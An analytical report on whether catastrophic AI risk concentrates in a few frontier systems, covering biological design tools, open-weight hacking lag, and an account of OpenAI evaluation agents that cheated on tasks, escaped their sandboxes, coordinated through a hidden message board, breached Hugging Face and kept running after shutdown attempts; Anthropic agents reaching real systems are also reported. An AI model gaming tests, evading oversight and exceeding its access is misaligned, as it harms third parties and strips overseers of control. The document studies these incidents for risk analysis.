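A biological design tool finds patterns in records of genes and proteins, much as a language model finds patterns in text. Some tools predict the shape of a protein or the effect of a change to it. Others propose new proteins or DNA sequences with a property the user wants. Biologists use these tools to look for antibiotics and improve vaccines. The worry is that someone could also use them to make a disease more dangerous.

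Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* puts the broadest biological models, such as the genome model Evo 2, in the same "general-purpose" category as GPT-5. But Evo 2 can't plan a budget or operate a command line, so it is narrow by the definition used here, however dangerous it turns out to be.

Experts who assessed the risk in 2025 were fairly calm about it. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded that AI tools for biology could already design simple molecules such as toxins, but that the harm would probably stay local. The tools could predict only a few of the features that make an existing pathogen more harmful. None could design a virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one to do so. About six months later, researchers at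 the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had made working viruses with genomes written entirely by an AI model. Those viruses infect only bacteria, and one that spreads among people would be far harder to design, but the committee's finding that no tool could design a virus already needed qualifying.

According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience assessed 57 leading AI biological tools and rated 13 Red, the highest level of concern, and another 15 Amber. The rating combines what a tool could do for a malicious user with how easy it is to obtain, so Red doesn't mean that a tool could start a pandemic. Bengio and colleagues report that eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) were fully open source.

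Anthropic has kept Model 2 to itself, but developers do not seem to restrict riskier tools more in general. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the same assessment found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and its accessibility. Documented safeguards are also rare outside frontier language models. In Epoch AI's database of 1,196 biology models released since September 2024, 95% of the frontier language models have some documented safeguard, compared with 1.4% of the rest.

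Cost helps keep the number of frontier developers small, but it is much less of a barrier for specialised models. Where Epoch AI could estimate the computation used to train a biology model, it ranged from 10^17 operations, about a day's work for one chip, to 10^24, which costs millions of dollars. Even the largest of these training runs used about a hundredth of the computation of a frontier one. Universities produce most of the published models, and Epoch AI thinks progress depends more on good data than on computing power. Zakaria (2026) adds in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that nobody can recall an open tool after its release.

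The number of models therefore matters in biology in a way that it doesn't for spam filters. If each new biology model had a one-in-a-thousand chance (an invented figure) of being both dangerous and open to everyone, the chance that at least one of 1,196 such models is both would be about 70%. The true figure per model may be far lower, but every additional developer adds another chance of an irreversible mistake.

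### What the tools need from their users

A biological design tool is of little use to someone who knows no biology. The user has to know what to ask for, prepare the right data, run the software and tell a promising design from a useless one. Someone then has to make the design in a laboratory and test it. The National Academies found that AI helps most with ideas and design, and does not necessarily make physical production easier.

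General models can increasingly do the computer work. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 of them, the newest from late 2025, on a protein-design project divided into a planning task and eight practical steps. The researchers withheld details that would help anyone misuse the project. Seven models, all from Anthropic and OpenAI, refused every task. Of the rest, the two best wrote more complete plans than 11 human specialists and were better at picking out the strongest designs. One of the two also matched the specialists at running the design software. However, the specialists had only an hour to write their plans, which favours the models because they write quickly.

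The whole project was much harder than its individual steps. Only Gemini 3 Pro got each of the eight steps fully right at least once in ten attempts, and multiplying its success rates for the steps gives about 2.7%, or about one complete success in 37 attempts. Running the model 37 times is cheap, but a novice wouldn't know which attempt had worked, and an expert who did know would have less need of the model.

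A defender of the concentration argument can use these results too. If a design tool becomes dangerous only when a general model supplies the missing skill, then the danger still requires a general system, and the premise needs only a small amendment. Zakaria partly supports this, since she thinks the risk "fundamentally changes" when design tools are connected to general-purpose AI that can plan and reason.

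But the amendment weakens the premise considerably. A trained biologist can run the tools without any general model, so a general system is only one of several sources of the skill. The general model also need not be a frontier system. Gemini 3 Pro was a public product in 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since built much stronger models. Guarding the few best systems would do little to stop a skilled team with open tools, or a less skilled team with an older chatbot. The defender's best remaining argument is that neither the tools nor the chatbots can do the laboratory work.

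### What happened when novices went into a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether general models help beginners with physical laboratory work. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. For eight weeks the participants worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for the work of making a virus, though none involved a dangerous virus.

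The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to the models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without access (6.6%). Such a small difference could easily be due to chance. The models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

So few people finished that the main comparison could reveal little. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to the models made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no benefit, but a tenfold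 improvement is very unlikely. People with the models also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect for work done entirely on a computer. Novices with models from about the same period were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help. Together, the two studies suggest that in mid-2025 a general model could supply much of a biologist's knowledge but little of a biologist's laboratory skill.

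The models have improved since then, but there is little new evidence about how much they help with laboratory work. SecureBio, the research group behind the protein-design test, reports that frontier models have passed human-expert scores on its biology benchmarks and are still improving. Benchmark scores were already high when Hong and colleagues ran their trial, though, so higher scores are weak evidence that models now help more in the laboratory. Participants in that trial could use GPT-5 for only the last two of the eight weeks, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. OpenAI had no definitive proof that GPT-5 could give novices meaningful help with known biological weapons, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that OpenAI treated the model as if it could, as a precaution.

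Some of the obstacles the novices faced may not last. Hong and colleagues point out that newer models built for biology make fewer of the errors that hampered their participants. Laboratories that run experiments with little or no human involvement are also coming into use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). If such laboratories accept orders from anyone, a customer's lack of laboratory skill will matter much less.

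The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and no participant had to join the steps into one continuous effort. But average novices are a poor proxy for the people of most concern, who might be trained, patient and working in a team. Even among the novices, five people completed the core tasks without AI.

No specialised model of 2026 looks able to cause a catastrophe by itself. But a frontier general model can't make a pathogen by itself either, so the second premise is inconsistent if it counts the general model as dangerous and the specialised design tool as safe. Both are parts of a larger effort, and as general models of ordinary quality become cheap, the specialised tool or the laboratory may be the scarcer part.

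### Narrow systems that make a disaster worse

A narrow system might also turn a limited disaster into a catastrophe, even if it couldn't cause one on its own. In August 2003 an alarm program failed at a power company in Ohio, and the operators didn't realise that their lines were dropping out of service. The fault began when power lines sagged into trees, but the alarm failure let it spread into a blackout that affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The program didn't use machine learning, but a model that forecasts demand or balances a power grid could also fail in a way that lets a fault spread.

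Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents to such cases. In a complex system whose parts depend closely on one another, several minor failures can combine into a disaster even when each part appears to work as intended. Chin's example is a supply chain run so efficiently that a small disruption sets off a collapse. Testing each model separately wouldn't reveal this danger.

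Narrow models can also be targets. The more a power company relies on a model, the more an attacker gains by disabling it or feeding it false data, especially if the staff have forgotten how to manage without it. The attacker might well be a frontier system, given how well such systems now hack test networks. In that case the frontier system would start the disaster, but the number of deaths would depend partly on how vulnerable the narrow systems were.

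Suppose ten companies supply a country's power, and mass death follows only if an attack disables at least eight of them. Each attack has a 30% chance of success. If the companies run ten different control models and the attacks are independent, the chance of losing eight or more is about 0.16%. If all ten run the same model with the same flaw, one successful method works everywhere and the chance is 30%, nearly 190 times as high. Real cases would fall somewhere between, because companies that buy different products may still depend on the same underlying model. In biology, Epoch AI found that about one model in five was adapted from an existing one, and a single family was by far the most common base.

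In this example, having more narrow models makes a catastrophe less likely, provided the models really are different. This counts against the stronger reading, which says their number makes no difference. It also gives a little support to the view that the variety of narrow models is reassuring, but only about shared failures, not about what a frontier system might do.

A narrow military model that replaced an officer's judgement could make a war much worse without planning anything. In 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The World Internet Conference lists risks to critical systems among those that have already caused considerable real harm, but its assessment leaves out military AI, where a narrow system's mistake could kill the most people.

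There are two good replies to this challenge. First, ordinary software already runs most of these systems and has the same weaknesses, so only the danger that machine learning adds should count. Second, operators may replace their narrow models with agents built on a few general ones, which would be more capable and more alike. The shared flaw in the example would then belong to a general system, and the concentration argument would explain more of the risk than it does now. But until that happens, the condition of narrow systems affects how bad a catastrophe could be, and guarding frontier developers doesn't improve it.

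### Harm that no single system causes

The concentration argument treats a catastrophe as the act of a system or a group of copies. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), calls this decisive risk, in which an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system ends human civilisation or permanently cripples it. She contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption, wear down a society's ability to cope. A shock that the society could once have survived then causes a collapse from which it doesn't recover.

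In her account, the final shock need not come from AI. An investigator who looked only at that shock might blame a financial crisis or a war, but the catastrophe would also have required earlier damage from many AI systems, each of which had passed its safety tests.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, while governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over more of these roles, people will lose bargaining power and institutions will have less reason to look after them. No AI system has to disobey anyone for this to happen. A company that insists on human workers loses business to one that doesn't, and a government that holds back may fall behind its rivals. The changes also reinforce one another, because companies that grow rich from AI can lobby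 for rules that favour still more of it.

The outcome would be a lasting loss of human control, which counts as catastrophic harm by the definition used here. The dispute is over whether people would lose their formal powers along with their economic ones. Voters could still tax AI owners and share out the proceeds, and people could use AI to see what was happening and organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such protections would last once the people they protect are no longer needed. The historical evidence is mixed. Governments that rely on oil revenue are often unresponsive to their citizens, though Norway's is an exception.

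Proponents of the concentration argument can reply that general systems would drive most of this. A narrow model that takes over credit scoring leaves the credit officers free to do something else, as earlier kinds of automation usually have. People lose their bargaining power across the whole economy only if machines can do nearly all the work they might move to, which requires general ability. This reply is strong against the argument about disempowerment, which hardly works without general systems, but weaker against Kasirzadeh's version. Police states already use face recognition, which is a narrow technology, and social media companies built their recommendation algorithms years before ChatGPT.

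Even where the reply succeeds, it implies that the amount of harm would depend on how widely organisations use general systems, which is where Narayanan and Kapoor place most risk. These systems can push people out of the economy only if companies and governments everywhere use them. A model that its developer keeps internal doesn't directly take jobs outside the company. Having a small number of developers would be compatible with either a good outcome or a bad one.

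Frontier developers also test mainly for risks other than gradual loss of control. Chin notes that their usual capability assessments are based on the risks of biological and other weapons, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control. Testing one model before release is a poor way to find gradual loss of control, because the danger comes from what thousands of organisations do after its release.

### How much of the argument is left

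Biological design tools are the best evidence against the stronger reading of the argument. They are narrow, many are open, and each new one adds a small chance that a dangerous capability becomes available to everyone. They also weaken the premise that only frontier general systems reach a dangerous level. They would refute that premise if a competent team could use them to cause mass death without a frontier model, but nobody has publicly shown this.

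Narrow systems in power grids, markets and armed forces count against only the stronger reading of the argument. Even if all the premises about capability were true, the number and variety of narrow systems would still affect how many people died in a catastrophe.

The argument from accumulative risk challenges the idea that a single system would be enough to cause a catastrophe, and especially that it could do so even if its developer never released it. The argument has little bearing on the comparison between narrow and general models, because general models would probably contribute more to the accumulated risk. Someone persuaded by Kasirzadeh can agree that the bank's eight hundred models matter little and still expect the catastrophe to come from systems that everybody uses.

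The weaker reading survives all three challenges. Thousands of harmless biology models would not show that the next one was harmless.

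## Whether dangerous capabilities stay in a few systems

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen since it began testing, according to its July report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected defenders. About five months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that also builds complete attacks without human help, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so they have a commercial reason to stress the danger. But they also quote the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model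 at hacking.

The concentration argument ties catastrophic risk to a few frontier systems. If Fasano and colleagues are right, a few companies were the only ones with this ability for about five months.

### Counting models above a fixed level

Training compute is the usual measure for counting powerful models, and the EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations. GPT-4 passed that threshold in 2023, with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models above it.

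*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 with more than 10^26 (both 90% ranges). Kumar and Manning estimated how much computing power the world would have for AI, set aside a share for training, and divided that share among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017–2023. They also expected each year to add more such models than the year before. The forecast will be too high if developers move a larger share of their chips from training models to running them, and the demand for tokens gives them a reason to do so.

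Kumar and Manning got a very different result when they set the threshold relative to the largest training run at the time. About 7 models a year came within a factor of three of that run, about 15 within a factor of ten, and 21 or 22 within a factor of about thirty. These numbers stayed roughly steady from year to year, although the ranges around them are wide.

Both results matter to the concentration argument because a frontier system is by definition near the highest capability reached so far. There will always be few of them, since older systems drop out of the count as newer ones arrive. But a model that could help with a mass-casualty attack while at the frontier can still do so after newer models overtake it. So "a few" can describe frontier systems, but that leaves out older models that are still dangerous, and the total number of systems above a dangerous level grows quickly.

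Counts based on computation also have practical problems. Epoch AI's May 2026 table lists GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25 operations and xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26, but labels both estimates speculative. It has no estimate for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, so any current count of systems above 10^26 operations is probably too low.

Training computation is also a poor guide to ability. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score. The open-weight model Kimi K2.5, trained with 5.8 × 10^24 operations, scores 148, while the original GPT-4, trained with more than three times as many, scores 126. A regulatory threshold of 10^25 operations would therefore include GPT-4 but miss Kimi, which is much stronger. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another leading open-weight model, falls just short of the threshold at an estimated 9.7 × 10^24.

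### How long a lead lasts

GPT-4 held the top score on the index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. According to Epoch AI, Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models to take the lead between then and June 2026. Those 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for as long as 100 days.

Epoch counts models here, and a company's new model often overtakes its own previous one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its o1 for the next 98, so OpenAI was ahead for more than six months. Epoch also counts any rise in the top score as a change of leader, however small. It finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about two points every seven weeks, while the uncertainty interval around the score of GPT-5.5 Pro, the leader in June, was almost 12 points wide.

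With leads this small, at least two companies have probably had models of similar ability for most of the time since early 2024. This counts against Bostrom's picture of one project far ahead of the rest, at least among released models, but is consistent with only a few companies being near the top. According to Epoch AI, every model to reach the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

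### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the overall leader by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the overall leader was not significantly better. The test is generous to open-weight models, because it counts one as having caught up if it beats the older leader in just 5% of repeated calculations on resampled benchmark results. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months.

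The index scores support the longer estimate. Epoch measured an average gap of eight points, with a 90% interval from seven to 11. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, eight points is about seven months of progress, and the interval runs from six months to more than nine. A four-month lag would be a gap of only a little under five points. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, also differ by eight points. So the four-month figure measures the lag behind the newest closed model that the best open model might plausibly equal, which is a weaker test than matching its score.

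UK AISI used GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones at hacking. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones suited to a novice with some technical background to ones suited to an expert. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February, while V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it. UK AISI also ran both on The Last Ones, its 32-step attack on a simulated company, where GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

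UK AISI based its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag on these results, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not at the frontier at the time, so V4-Pro lagged the frontier by more than seven months on that test.

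The long attack is closer to what the concentration argument describes, because the model has to plan and keep going without help. UK AISI still treats it as weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has only a few such simulations and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of the task. CAISI also found a sizeable gap, judging GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models. The Decoder reported that when CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested a later model, Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin.

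UK AISI warned that its results didn't predict whether open-weight models would match the jumps of April. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, came close. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, on an Epoch index made up only of hacking tests. If Barry counts from August, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, those closed models slightly predate Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3 may not quite have caught up with Mythos Preview.

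Estimates of the gap based on general ability are mostly shorter. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a gap of 4.4 months, calculated by Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, from METR's measurements of the length of task models can complete half the time. Mozilla also found that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models, compared with 5.5 for closed ones. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. But copying an existing ability is usually easier than being first to it, so there is little reason to expect the faster rate to last until they catch up.

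The lag also depends on the day of measurement. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts it from the first day a publicly available closed model matched the score of the best open one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer published the weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December, because nobody had published a better open-weight model in the meantime. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

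| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, average since 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average over five months | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026, in Tom's Hardware | Length of task completed half the time | 4.4 months |
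| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 a month later |

For dangerous capabilities, the true lag is probably nearer the top of this range than the bottom. Estimates of the lag are longer for hacking than for general ability, and Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests.

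### What the lag leaves out

All these estimates count from when a company releases a model or offers it to some users, so they leave out the time the model spent in the laboratory. If that time is six months, as it was for GPT-4, and an open-weight model arrives four months after the release, the public gets the ability ten months after the developer first used it. The gap between rival laboratories may be shorter, because developers of open-weight models also use them privately before publishing.

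Withholding models can shrink the measured lag between open-weight models and the best public model. Suppose open-weight models are four months behind, and the leading companies then release nothing for four months while improving their private models at the usual rate. The measured lag falls to zero, but the real gap is still four months. Anthropic and OpenAI both held models back in 2026, so a shorter measured lag that year could reflect faster progress by open-weight developers or more withholding by the leading companies.

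The lag also doesn't reflect the hardware needed to run a model. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for serving it lists 64 or more specialised chips. Tom's Hardware summarises Mozilla's view as being that such models are open, but most people who have them can't run them. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the leader on the index Mozilla used. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. An ability therefore reaches well-equipped organisations first, and hobbyists some months later.

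A group that downloads the weights, like one that steals them, still needs the chips to run thousands of copies, but smaller operations are cheap. UK AISI estimates that a full-length attempt at The Last Ones costs about $46 with GLM-5.2, so a thousand attempts would cost about $46,000, which a criminal gang could easily afford.

### Whether keeping models internal would widen the gap

Keeping its best model internal stops a company's rivals from catching up through distillation, which means training their own models on a stronger model's outputs. The Decoder suggests that distillation may help explain why Kimi K3 was so much worse at hacking than the US models. The mechanism may be that public models refuse many hacking requests, so rivals have fewer examples to copy. If so, a fully internal model would be even harder to imitate.

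However, rivals have other ways to catch up, and restrictions in one country don't bind companies in another. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Chinese companies were adapting open-weight models for hacking while some US companies slowed their releases over security risks. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known software flaws, ahead of two of the strongest public US models. The think tank ORF Middle East argues that restrictions moved the frontier without reducing attacks, since Chinese laboratories now lead in open-weight releases.

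Mythos Preview is the closest thing to a test of whether restricting a model slows rivals. Anthropic restricted it, and a roughly comparable open-weight model appeared about five months later, which is no longer than the usual lag for released models. This suggests the restriction slowed rivals very little. But it is a single case, and the model was never strictly internal. Anthropic announced what it could do, so rivals knew the goal was reachable, and dozens of organisations used it. Model 2 has given competitors much less to work with. Internal-only use would probably widen the gap between a developer and its rivals somewhat, and more if the private model also speeds up the developer's research. It would certainly make the gap harder to measure.

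### After the head start

Some abilities are dangerous once they reach a fixed level, while others, like Drexler's codebreaking laptop, are dangerous only relative to what others have. Hacking is partly relative, because defenders' models improve too. Helping someone make a pathogen is closer to a fixed danger, because human immune systems don't improve when AI does. If the danger is relative, the frontier system remains the main concern even as the ability spreads. If it is fixed, the second premise of the concentration argument, that only frontier general systems reach the dangerous level, is true for some months and becomes false when other systems reach that level too.

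Some people conclude that safety measures at a few companies only delay the spread of dangerous capabilities, and that everyone else has to prepare. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) reads a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an alliance of five English-speaking countries that share intelligence, as an admission that governments can no longer limit powerful hacking tools to people with good intentions. UK AISI calls the lag between frontier and open-weight models "preparation time" for defenders. On this view, wide access to models is part of the preparation. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. ORF Middle East adds that American companies limit their strongest hacking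 models to a few hundred approved organisations, and that nobody can know in advance which organisations attackers will choose.

Others conclude that dangers appear first at the frontier, so that is where warning and control are possible, since a developer can't take back published weights. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI, also quoted by The Next Web, thinks the industry shouldn't publish dangerous capabilities at all, because hospitals can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

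The best evidence that a head start is useful comes from the months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June, more than three and a half times the highest monthly total before the announcement. Disclosed flaws can be fixed, so the rise is at least partly good news. But a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, for about $1,000 each.

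The spread of this hacking ability has not caused a catastrophe. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on open models, argued in early October that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. A wave of critical software flaws that people called "Black October" followed later that month. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) largely stood by his view, though nervously, and conceded that "fine" undersold the turbulence for anyone who hadn't expected it. So far his view looks right about catastrophe, although GLM-5.3 had been available for only a couple of months. The absence of a catastrophe also suggests that the level of hacking ability needed to cause one, if such a level exists, is higher than the level that has spread.

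If so, the first system to reach that level will very probably belong to a frontier developer, as the concentration argument implies. Invented figures can illustrate how the risk divides after that. Suppose three developers hold a dangerous ability for five months, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance per month of causing a catastrophe. Their combined risk is about 0.15%. Then a thousand groups obtain the ability, each with a one-in-a-million chance per month because most have less hardware and no wish to hurt anyone. Together the groups add about 0.1% a month, so their total risk passes the developers' five-month total in a month and a half. If defenders have used the five months to cut the groups' chances by 90%, it takes fifteen months.

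Guarding the first few holders of a dangerous capability and preparing for later ones are both worth doing, and the preparation depends on what the first holders disclose. Defenders could use the months after April to prepare because Anthropic announced what Mythos Preview could do and gave them access. If Anthropic had kept the model secret, Z.ai might still have released GLM-5.3 around September, and far fewer flaws would have been fixed by then.

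## What unreleased systems have done outside their developers

In July 2026, agents using one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The public learned of the model because of the break-in, whereas Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The break-in is the best test so far of the premise that a system can do serious harm even if its developer never releases it. Several smaller incidents emerged afterwards, mostly because the break-in prompted AI companies to search their own records.

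### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI tested how well its models could hack using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and bring back a hidden code as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that OpenAI intended to have no route to the internet. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the filters that block dangerous hacking in its public products.

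According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, two models took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. The other was a research model of similar scale that only a small number of staff used and that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

On 8 July some of the agents got past the network controls. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but they had also found a way to leave one another messages in shared infrastructure. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the test joined this message board and had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. The unreleased model accounted for about 95% of the agents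 involved.

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198. Most of the agents had already obtained their hidden code by cheating, but they believed that an automated grader would read their records and fail them for it, so they broke into Hugging Face to look for clues about the grader. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how the agents got the code, so the attack did not improve their scores.

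The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials for its internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data into public datasets. They went from a single server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers.

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion before OpenAI knew about it. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, as Dubach notes, and disclosed the attack three days later. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

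By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI's systems, where they gained administrator control of a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July led staff to the activity, and the next day they found Hugging Face's credentials among files the agents had stored. They blocked the test and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down everything that used that family of models, but on 29 July it found one more version still running.

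OpenAI had several warnings. Agents first left each other messages on 12 May, during training, and an internal team saw agents using the board and reaching the internet later that month. On 27 June an alert led responders to the ExploitGym agents, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. In early July the agents overloaded the shared service and caused an outage. After discovering that agents had gained administrator control of the service, responders took it offline and closed the known gaps. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents escaped again within a day or so.

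OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with the outage did not know how much the messages mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. This supports METR's earlier warning that a model can become dangerous during training, before its developer has decided what to do with it.

The independent account has limits. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information, and they could not query the unreleased model. There were so many records that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, for much of the analysis. They say they can't rule out that it misled them. The agreed scope excluded whether the agents would have done something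 worse in other circumstances, which is the question that matters most for catastrophic risk.

### Whether the agents were one system

The concentration argument works best if "one system" means one set of weights that one developer runs as a coordinated group of instances. The July agents come fairly close to this, since nearly all of them ran on the same weights and OpenAI supplied the hardware.

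They also coordinated to a surprising degree. One agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and Wijk and colleagues traced the work of nine out of 30 randomly sampled agents back to it. The agents developed conventions for claiming jobs and asking others to pause. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the other agents. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached goals that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached, however long it ran.

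But the coordination often broke down. One agent's programs kept blocking another's work, and requests to pause went unanswered. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the swarm as "not a perfectly coherent intelligence". By the morning of 12 July, the runs of all the main coordinators of the attack had ended, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply, partly because the agents had found little that would help them fool the grader.

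The July attack partly explains why copies of a model would agree on anything, which Karnofsky had left open. The agents were stuck on similar problems and inclined to help one another. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate on some tasks, and it believes the habit carried over to tasks where it had not allowed them to communicate. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in, even though agents recognised that it was out of scope and unethical.

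However, the copies were all trying to pass a test, and agreeing on how to cheat is much easier than agreeing on how to run a country. The incident is good evidence that copies of a model can organise themselves without anyone telling them to, but weak evidence that they would organise around a long-term aim of their own.

The group's membership was not fixed either. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's systems. If the group was one system, it could replace its members and even its weights. The 1,200 agents are probably best described as one system, in a loose sense, for a few days. They would probably have remained many separate systems if OpenAI had closed the channel between them.

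The group's safety depended more on whether the agents could talk to each other than on how each behaved alone. A developer that treats its agents as independent when it estimates risk will count 1,200 small chances of trouble and miss what the agents can do once they share discoveries.

### Anthropic's three breaches and the UK test

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its hacking tests for cases in which a model had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, or about one in 23,500, in which models broke into the real systems of three organisations in total. The earliest was in April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside company that ran the tests had left the connection open.

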